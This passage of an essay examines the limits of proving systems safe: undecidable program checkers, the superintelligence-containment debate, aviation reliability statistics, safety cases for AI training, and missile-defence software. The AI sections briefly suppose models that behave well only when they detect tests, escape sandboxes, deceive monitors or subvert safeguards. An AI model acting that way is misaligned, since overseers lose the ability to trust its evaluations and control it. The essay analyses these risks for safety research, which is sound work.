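All three results follow from a general theorem about rules that concern only visible behaviour. Certificates can confirm every program in a category exactly when a finite record of events is enough to establish that a program belongs, whatever it does later. Pérez-Acle uses this to advise people who write rules. Evidence can confirm that a program "publishes a signed statement before acting", but not that it "never acts improperly".

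The problem arises even with ordinary programs. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved, states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that checks these even numbers in order and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so every feasible test run passes, but certifying the program would require proving the conjecture.

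Any gatekeeper whose certificates never clear an unsafe program also misses some safe program. That program searches for a certificate of its own safety and, if it finds one, opens the safe, which is the forbidden act. If such a certificate existed, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be false. So no certificate exists, the search never ends, and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking procedure. One could add it to the approved list by hand, but the new list would miss another program built the same way.

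### A time limit

Real computers do not let programs run forever, and a time limit makes all three rules decidable. If a program may run for at most a million steps, the gatekeeper can run it for a million steps in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and see what happens. (For the third rule there must also be a limit on the number of requests.)

Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can get the same answer faster for every program by reading the code. A program can run the gatekeeper's checking procedure on its own code, then open the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and do nothing if it is "forbidden". Any verdict that arrives well before the time limit is therefore wrong. So a checker that is always right must take roughly the whole time limit on some programs, even very short ones.

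A demonstration of this tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program written to defeat it, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

Limiting a program's memory makes the check possible in principle, but it may still take too long to be practical. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* different states, so after that many steps it must have stopped or begun to repeat itself. Any checker that is always right may need roughly as many steps. With only 100 bits, this is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years.

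### How often random programs cause trouble

These are worst-case results, and most of the programs in the proofs were built only to defeat a checker. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within the first few steps.

A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4, but it missed 30.2% of those of length 24. With 32 steps, it missed 0.2% of the longest ones. Longer programs need longer tests, and no fixed test length is enough for all programs, but tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program in this sample.

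However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that obeyed the rule about secrets, depending on program length. All the wrongly rejected programs that Pérez-Acle examined published the same endless series in both runs, but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one run had published more of the series than the other.

Random instructions are a poor guide to the programs that people or AI systems write, and Pérez-Acle does not offer these figures as estimates for deployed systems. The figures do show that the obstacle is rare in at least one large population of programs. But someone who wants to get a program past the gatekeeper can write the rare kind on purpose.

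### From all programs to one program

When Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper, the Max Planck Society, which employed some of them, issued a press release that accurately reported that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. But the release's title, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim.

Undecidability means that every checking procedure fails on some program. It does not follow that some program defeats every procedure, because different procedures may fail on different programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It noted that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

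We may still be unable to certify some individual programs. The Goldbach program is either safe or unsafe, but nobody knows which yet. And if the gatekeeper accepts only proofs from a fixed set of axioms, those proofs are certificates, so some safe program will have no proof. But engineers choose what to build, so they don't have to certify whatever program they are given. An engineer who received the Goldbach program could make it safe by deleting the instruction that opens the safe. CSER points out that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

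Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. They also argue that proof methods that work only for restricted programs are useless here, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be restricted in that way. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but in practice has reasons for choosing particular ones.

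CSER could have gone further, because a machine may run any program and still be unable to do a particular forbidden thing. A web browser runs whatever code a website sends it, but gives that code no instruction for deleting the visitor's files. If the browser works as designed, the code can't delete those files, so nobody has to predict whether it will.

This answer works for an operation like opening a safe, which designers can identify and withhold. Harm to people is harder to identify. Alfonseca and colleagues represent it as a single instruction in the program, but a machine that can only print text might do harm by persuading somebody to do something harmful. Pérez-Acle warns that the forbidden operation in the theorems is a specified event and not a model of harm. Designers would have to define harm before they could withhold it from a machine, even if computers could solve the halting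 problem. Undecidability also does not support the broader claim that aligning AI with human values is contradictory as a whole.

CSER accepts that an AI system may be too complicated to predict in practice. That is a serious difficulty, but better tools or a simpler design can reduce it, which is not true of a mathematical impossibility.

### Refusing whatever cannot be proved safe

Harrison and colleagues had already explained in 1976 how to handle an undecidable question in practice, using the example of grammars. A grammar is ambiguous if it allows some text to be read in two ways, and no procedure can determine this for every grammar. Designers of programming languages instead use a test that many unambiguous grammars pass and no ambiguous grammar does. A grammar that fails may still be unambiguous, but most programming languages have grammars that pass.

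Pérez-Acle's *admission theorem* states exactly when a gatekeeper can work in this way. Let *P* be the set of all programs that obey the rule, *O* the set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and *A* the set that it does admit. It needs

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

so that it admits everything it must and nothing that breaks the rule. If the gatekeeper has to give a verdict on every program, this is possible exactly when some decidable set *A* fits between the other two. If it may keep some programs waiting forever, it is enough that certificates can confirm every member of *A*. The original demand sets *O* equal to *P*, which leaves no room between them. With a smaller *O* the task can become easy. A gatekeeper that only has to admit programs which load a number and return it can recognise them at a glance.

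The Linux operating system uses a gatekeeper of this kind. Its core, the kernel, has full control of the machine, and eBPF lets people add small programs to the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program could crash the machine or expose private data, so a *verifier* checks each program before the kernel loads it. The verifier works through the possible paths in the code and tracks the values each variable might have. If a program might read memory outside its permitted area, or if the verifier cannot establish that the program ends, the kernel refuses to load it. Until 2019 the verifier rejected every program with a loop. It now accepts loops that it can follow to the end within one million instructions.

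The verifier also rejects some harmless programs. Suppose a program looks up an entry in a ten-entry table, and the entry number is always between 0 and 9, but the reason is too indirect for the verifier to prove it. The verifier rejects the program until the programmer adds a check that the number is in range, even though the check will never fail. Pérez-Acle proves that any verifier that accepts only safe programs must reject infinitely many safe ones. How many useful programs it rejects in practice depends on what people submit, and programmers learn to write code that it can verify.

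A cruder check can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "admit a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it" on every possible program of a very simple kind, with between three and five internal states. The rule never admitted an unsafe program. It admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. The eBPF verifier analyses programs in far more detail, so these percentages are not estimates of how many safe programs it admits.

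If such losses are unacceptable, a gatekeeper can let programs run and block the forbidden operation when a program attempts it. This requires no prediction, but the program may stop halfway through its work, which may be acceptable for a traffic filter but disastrous for a flight computer. It also works only for prohibitions. The gatekeeper can prevent a program from opening the safe, but it has no comparable way to make a program answer a request.

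## Proving that a system fails less than once in a billion hours

Nobody can prove that an airliner will never crash. Engines break, sensors ice up, and the software is far larger than the programs the eBPF verifier checks. Aviation regulators therefore limit how often a catastrophic failure may happen. But the limit is so low that no practical amount of testing can show that a new aircraft meets it.

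### Where the billion comes from

Each way in which an aircraft's systems could cause a disaster may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. AMC 25.1309, the European regulators' guidance, traces this limit to past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so all the systems together could cause at most one such accident in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of that limit.

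*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the American version of the target, which leaves out software faults. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that only just meets the target has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. They don't think the target is unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

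### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. After a clean run of T hours, statisticians conventionally reject any failure rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

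To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Testing more machines at once shortens the wait, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies only about 100 million hours in 30 years, a thirtieth of what is needed.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) start from a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testers with one machine should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 machines they would still expect to wait 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

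Testing faster than real time works only for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers also have to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough either. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment, assuming that reliability would keep improving at the same pace. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In one military-style command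 system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

### What a clean record permits one to expect

An upper bound on the failure rate does not give the probability that the next flight will be safe. For that, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayes' theorem, which combines what an observer believed beforehand with what the test showed. Their observer starts out ignorant and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of a further t hours without one is

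$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this gives a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the next billion. In general, after any period without a failure, the chance of surviving as long again is 50%, so anyone who wants to claim a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours must first observe a billion hours without a failure.

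Littlewood and Strigini argue that other ways of representing ignorance cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An observer who already trusts the system needs less testing, but then most of their confidence comes from that prior trust. In one of their examples, the system must have a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test covers only 1,000 hours. The observer who accepts the system already believed it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raised this to 50%.

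### Several programs and a vote

Computers with separate power supplies and casings usually break down at different times, so a vote among them protects against worn-out parts. Engineers hoped to protect against bugs in the same way, by having separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification.

If three versions are each wrong once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli convert this to roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. Testers could check each version to the one-in-a-million level in about five weeks. Without independence, the system's hourly failure probability could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

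In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the experimenters ran every version on the same million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the fewer than 200 expected if failures were independent at that average rate. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers disputed the experiment, but according to Butler and Finelli, later experiments confirmed its conclusion.

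Programmers sometimes make the same mistake, but even versions written by programmers with nothing in common can fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of these and on no others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but they actually fail together once in 10,000.

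Littlewood and Strigini accept that writing several versions of a program improves reliability, though by much less than if the versions failed independently, and the improvement is hard to measure. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

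### Driverless cars

The same arithmetic is less discouraging for cars, because human drivers set a lower standard. In 2013 about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Their combined driving time would be 11 million hours, less than 1/200 of the time the aviation target requires.

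Driverless cars now accumulate miles much faster because companies have since put them into commercial service. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, most of them at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, set off airbags or led to suspected serious injuries than human drivers had on comparable roads. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer. Waymo itself reported 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 127 million miles through September 2025.

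These distances are long enough to show whether Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where they drive, provided the comparison is fair. They are too short to show the same for deaths, which are much rarer. Even if nobody had died in 127 million miles, the upper bound would be 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate of 2013. To claim that it matches that rate, a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one.

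Some questions would remain even with more miles. The national death rate includes deaths on motorways, in old cars and from drunk driving, so it may be the wrong comparison for a new taxi in a city. Miles in a warm city are poor evidence about driving on snow. Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven by last year's version count only if the updates have not introduced a new danger.

### Safe without proof

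A new airliner may meet the 10⁻⁹ target on its first flight, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody would know until long afterwards, if ever. They mention US telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. These exchanges were complex and contained a lot of software, and their owners learned how reliable they were by using them.

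The obstacle is therefore the standard of proof, not the aircraft. Someone who confuses the two may reject a good aircraft, or keep redesigning it in the hope of a proof that no redesign would supply. It is more dangerous to treat a thousand hours without a failure as proof of safety, because even a system that fails every few thousand hours may run that long without failing. A missile shield cannot even be tested this way, because nobody can stage a realistic attack.

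### Asking for something else

Designers can ask less of the software. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that rate, since by the rule of three it takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Separate safety mechanisms must then provide the rest of the protection, which costs money and again raises the question of whether the software and its backups might all fail at once. The case that they won't is more convincing if the backup is a simple electrical circuit than if it is another program.

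Civil aviation instead changed what counts as proof. A maximum probability of software errors was considered for its software standard, DO-178, but no available method of estimating that probability was judged to deserve enough confidence. The standard therefore sets no maximum and gives guidance on good practice and documentation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a later standard that gives almost the same reason for offering no guidance on such predictions.

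Littlewood and Strigini object that guidelines of this kind "fall far short of providing the assurance needed". The documents show how carefully people worked, but the link between that effort and a particular failure rate is weak. They calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project would still have a one in twelve chance of failure. Even ten successes would be hard to establish, because each product would need an enormous amount of use to show that it was ultra-reliable.

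This objection is right about the number, but it does not follow that aircraft would be safer without the software. Flight-control computers can protect against pilot error, so refusing to certify them would also lead to accidents. A sensible regulator would compare the two risks, although one of them has no reliable estimate.

Staged release lets a few people use the system first and extends its use if nothing goes wrong. The Bayesian formula gives some support for this, because after a million hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next 10,000 hours is only about 1%. However, the early users are then part of the test, and waiting for evidence makes little sense if the first failure could be a catastrophe.

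Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a *safety case* in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state exactly what they are claiming, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Critics can then challenge a specific claim instead of a general assurance.

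The developer also has to state where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, warns that drawing this boundary too widely makes designers responsible for risks they cannot control. Abadi and colleagues identified the same mistake in unrealizable specifications.

A safety case can combine tests, proofs and the developer's past record rather than rely on effort alone, but the combination may add less than people hope. Littlewood and Strigini find that a good record followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

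### Safety cases for training AI

AI companies have begun to borrow the method. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training of a frontier model in this way. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI describes as a comprehensive, structured and evidence-based argument about risk.

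OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. For now, it offers initial guidelines. As The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include removing rewards for cheating, attacking the company's own training sandboxes to find weaknesses, and monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. They do not cover the use of a model after training.

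These precautions may well reduce the risk, but listing them does not show how much remains. OpenAI does address the quality of the evidence in one guideline, where it advises developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress. Any calculation based on a record without failures assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a million tests without a failure are almost no evidence of how it will behave outside testing.

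In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before each stage of release and several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others may prevent harm. The extra layers help less if they tend to fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. For example, a model that can escape from a sandbox may also be good at deceiving the monitor.

OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine specific claims. These include the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' safeguards during internal use, which evidence could at least refute.

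Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can justify continuing AI development. He writes that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement without a principled basis while under heavy pressure to approve, so he expects safety cases to be used to approve dangerous work. He would rather have governments restrict AI development now, for example by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such limits wouldn't require anyone to prove a model safe first, but they would also stop some harmless work.

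## Missile-defence software that must work the first time it is used

Aircraft makers who cannot prove a failure rate of one in a billion hours can still fly their aircraft and learn from years of service. The makers of a defence system against nuclear missiles could not learn this way, because the first real use of their software would be in a nuclear war.

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked what it would mean if people's security no longer depended on threatening to retaliate against a Soviet attack (WBUR, *President Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' vs. the laws of physics*, 2025). He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars.

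A long-range missile is easiest to find in the first few minutes, while its motor burns. It then releases a "bus" that sends about ten warheads, and perhaps many decoys, along slightly different paths. These coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, then fall through the atmosphere in as little as 40 seconds. SDI's planners wanted weapons for each stage, some on satellites and some on the ground. The software controlling them would have to detect an attack, work out where it came from and where it was going, track every missile, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check whether each shot had hit.

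### Six properties of the task

David Parnas, a software engineer, had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no objection to defence research. In 1985 he served on a panel that advised the SDI Organization, the Pentagon office in charge of the missile-defence programme, on computing. He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays with his letter. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) lists six properties of the task that would prevent anyone from trusting the software.

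Software that aims weapons contains assumptions about its targets, such as how they move and how they appear to a sensor. The Soviet Union would decide what its warheads and decoys were like, and could change them on the day of battle. Parnas therefore expected "subtle but fatal errors" in any program written beforehand.

The enemy would also attack the network that connected the computers, sensors and weapons, and nobody could predict which parts would survive. Parnas had seen programs keep working after losing equipment only where engineers knew the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear war.

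Nobody could test the missile-defence system under realistic conditions. Even a small change to a military aircraft's software requires ground tests and then flights in conditions close to battle, and bugs still appear in combat.

Programmers normally correct such bugs in the field. They have flown to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. They would have no time for this in a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

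Every calculation would have a deadline, since a correct aim is useless after the missile has passed. Engineers usually meet such deadlines by working out the heaviest possible computing load and building a schedule for it into the program. In missile defence, the attacker would determine the load and could destroy some of the computers needed to handle it.

Finally, the software would be larger than any before it. It would have to connect many kinds of sensors and weapons, most with large programs of their own, and separate teams would keep changing those programs for years.

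### Why better programmers would not help

Parnas argued on mathematical grounds that even the most competent programmers in the world could not avoid serious bugs. Engineers describe most traditional products with continuous functions, for which a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. If a beam bends slightly under one load, it will bend only slightly more under a slightly heavier one, so a few tests reveal a lot about the loads in between. Software lacks this property, so a program may handle 999 targets correctly and stop at the thousandth.

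Engineers cannot test every case instead, because there are too many. Fifty independent yes-or-no conditions have about 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take more than 35 years to test at a million a second. Software also rarely has the repetition that makes computer hardware easier to test. Hardware has a vast number of possible states too, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely.

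Programmers therefore work by trial and error. They spend at least as much time testing and correcting a program as writing it, and companies release it when managers decide that new errors are turning up slowly enough.

In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to rebuild one of the Navy's programs with the methods that academics recommended. They expected this to take two to four years, but the work was still going on in 1985. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them. They worked best for people who had already built something similar, and nobody had built a missile shield like this one.

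He was equally doubtful that the software could be proved correct. The programs whose proofs he had seen were well under 500 lines long, and a proof would show only that the program met its specification, which might itself be wrong. He did not expect the artificial intelligence of the time to help either. Much of it copied the rules of human experts, and he pointed out that there might be no experts who could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

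Parnas wrote that he "could not do it" even with "all the resources that I wanted", and he did not expect another 20 years of research to change this. In his introduction, he wrote that many computer scientists believe such systems cannot be built. But the six properties mostly support his other conclusion, that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The two conclusions differ because a shield might work even if nobody had reason to trust it.

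### Choosing a design that the software can handle

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days that summer and reported in December. In *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the group agreed with Parnas that software engineering faced fairly inflexible limits on complexity and reliability, and that only a war could test the whole system. But it concluded that the technology of the next several years would be good enough if the designers chose the right *architecture*, meaning how they divided the system into parts and connected them.

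Contractors had begun with the sensors and weapons and treated the software that coordinated them as something to add later, at less than 5% of the total cost. The panel wanted software requirements to shape the whole design, even if the result looked unconventional.

In a centralised design, one database tracks every object in the sky and one plan assigns every weapon, so an error in either can disable the whole system. The panel preferred "battle groups" of nearby satellites, whose membership would change as the satellites orbited. Each group would share its sensor readings and fight on its own if it lost contact. Commanders would still decide whether to fight, and would send the groups priorities when they could. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but according to the panel, tight coordination to prevent this would improve performance by only about 20%.

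Battle groups were a good way round one of Parnas's difficulties. An enemy who jams the network causes unpredictable delays, and Fischer and colleagues had just proved that such delays can keep computers from ever reaching agreement. The defence can't wait for the delays to end while a missile is in flight. Battle groups can work without full agreement, though they waste some shots as a result.

The panel also thought that loosely connected parts would make the shield easier to test. Planners trusted America's nuclear missiles even though nobody had ever fired them all at once. If one type hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, they expected about 80% of such missiles to hit in a war, because a fault in one missile generally does not cause a fault in another. Tests of a few battle groups might similarly show how all of them would perform. The panel also recommended large simulations and sending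 simulated attack data to satellites already in orbit.

The comparison with missiles is weaker than it looks because missiles often fail separately, as different parts wear out, while the battle groups would probably run copies of the same program. A decoy that deceived one group could then deceive all of them within the same few minutes. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together more often than independent failures would have, even though different people had written them, and identical copies would have every bug in common.

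Supporters of SDI had more faith in simulation. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* argues that a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one, so commanders could test the software under realistic conditions. The premise is correct, but the simulation would include only the kinds of decoys its designers had thought of. If American engineers were wrong about Soviet decoys, the program and the simulation could both contain the same mistake, and the program would still pass the test.

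### Near-perfect or good enough to deter

The Eastport panel expected the first version of the shield to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners less certain of the outcome of an attack, but not to be "near-perfect". With a version built between 2000 and 2010, it might be that no planner could be reasonably sure an attack would succeed. This was a much more modest goal than making nuclear weapons obsolete.

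In a 1986 exchange in *Science* about the panel's work, one critic, Herbert Lin, worried that deterrence had become the primary goal. Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, replied for the panel that Lin and Parnas were each pursuing a personal crusade. They pointed out that "deterrence" appeared only three times in the report, once in a White House quotation and twice in connection with offensive missiles. They said their job had been to discuss technology and management, not to propose national policy.

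Nobody can judge whether software is feasible without some idea of how well it has to work. The panel's standard was that an attacker could not be sure of success. That is deterrence whether or not the report uses the word, so counting how often the word appears does not answer Lin's argument.

The same shield could fail one standard and meet the other. If it stopped 95% of an attack with 10,000 warheads, the other 500 could destroy every large American city, so it would fall far short of Reagan's goal. But a Soviet planner hoping to destroy America's missiles before America can launch them would not know which 500 warheads would get through, and might decide not to attack.

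Congress asked its scientific advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, whether SDI was feasible. The office's *SDI* (1988) describes a programme in three phases. The first would make Soviet planners less confident, the second would protect many military targets, and only the third would "eliminate the threat posed by nuclear ballistic missiles". On optimistic assumptions, a first-phase system might be ready between 1995 and 2000 and stop anything from a few warheads to a modest fraction of them. The SDI Organization said that neither it nor Reagan had ever adopted the goal of a leakproof shield.

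For the first phase, SDI officials proposed *adaptive preferential defence*, in which the defender gives up some targets in order to save more of the others. The Office's example has 2,000 warheads attacking 1,000 targets, such as missile silos. Half of the targets face one warhead each and the other half face three. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random, each warhead has a 50% chance of getting through, and the expected number of surviving targets is

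$$500 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 500 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 \approx 312$$

If it starts with the targets that face only one warhead, it saves all 500 of them. The remaining 500 interceptors can save another 166 targets, using three for each, for a total of 666.

The defender abandons the other 334. This makes sense for missile silos, because the surviving missiles can retaliate, but a government could hardly abandon a third of its cities. The software would also have to predict where each warhead was going and distinguish warheads from decoys. Good coordination more than doubles the number of survivors in this example, so a shield that used this tactic would rely heavily on its software, the part of the system that Parnas trusted least.

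Parnas and Seitz both sat on the study's advisory panel, although the Office alone was responsible for its conclusions. The Office saw a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically, which it defined as losing at least 90% of the system's performance, the first time it was used in a war. It noted that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many changes. SDI officials replied that the software problems were manageable. They said the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without complete tests of either.

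The lack of a realistic test matters less for deterrence than for Reagan's goal of ending dependence on nuclear retaliation. People who give up retaliation and rely on a shield must know that it will work. Deterrence may only require that the enemy can't be sure the shield will fail, and the enemy can't stage a full test either. But an enemy who discovers a flaw may understand the shield better than its owners do, so a country that relies on the enemy's doubts still needs nuclear missiles of its own.

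### The larger goal returns

The United States never built the shield that Reagan described. The Atlantic Council's *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome* recounts that the National Missile Defense Act of 1999 sought only a limited defence against smaller states such as North Korea and Iran, and relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. This made the domain assumptions much easier to meet, since engineers could plan for a few missiles with simple decoys.

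President Donald Trump restored the larger goal in an executive order of 27 January 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* quotes the order as calling for defence against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland". This includes attacks by "peer" countries and covers cruise and hypersonic missiles as well as ballistic ones. Trump later named the project Golden Dome and promised to complete it within three years for $175 billion. He said it would finish the job that Reagan had started, with a success rate "very close to 100 percent", 404 Media reported.

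The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026) estimates that a system broadly like the one in the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Just over $1 trillion of this would go on buying the system, with about 70% of that spent on interceptors in space.

The Eastport panel's figures help explain why weapons in orbit cost so much. A satellite whose weapons reach 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5% of the Earth, so if an enemy launches all its missiles from one place, only about 2.5% of the satellites are close enough to shoot while the missiles' motors are burning. One shot at each of 100 missiles would therefore require 4,000 interceptors in orbit, of which 3,900 would be out of range.

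The Budget Office concluded that a country with a large nuclear arsenal, such as Russia or China, could overwhelm even this expensive system, and that some missiles would reach their targets (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

General Michael Guetlein, who leads Golden Dome, replied that the Budget Office had not estimated the cost of what he is building. His own estimate is $185 billion, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The Budget Office had described its design as "one illustrative approach", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that the office suggested two possible reasons for the gap: the Pentagon might be planning something more limited than the order describes,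 or it might expect other budgets to pay for part of it.

The Cipher Brief reports that Guetlein has also told Congress he will not produce space-based interceptors for the boost phase, when the motors are burning, unless they prove affordable and can be built in large numbers. Without the whole space-based layer, the Budget Office's design would still include about $300 billion in purchases. So either the Budget Office's other prices are too high, or Guetlein is building much less than the order requires.

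Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. Frederick Lamb is an astrophysicist who worked on an American Physical Society study of missile defence, and Laura Grego directs research on global security at the Union of Concerned Scientists. They write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years without demonstrating that any of its systems could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

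The programme's leaders now say that Golden Dome will focus first on smaller threats, such as an attack by an emerging missile power or a strike on America's leaders. Lamb and Grego doubt that it can stop even these. A single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, and North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with several warheads each and sophisticated decoys. The existing ground-based system has had only a few tests against long-range missiles, and these were scripted to favour success and included no realistic decoys. The motors of modern solid-fuel missiles burn for less than three minutes, which leaves space-based interceptors very little time to reach them. The War on the Rocks article recommends cancelling the space-based interceptors and pursuing arms control instead.

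### What forty years have changed

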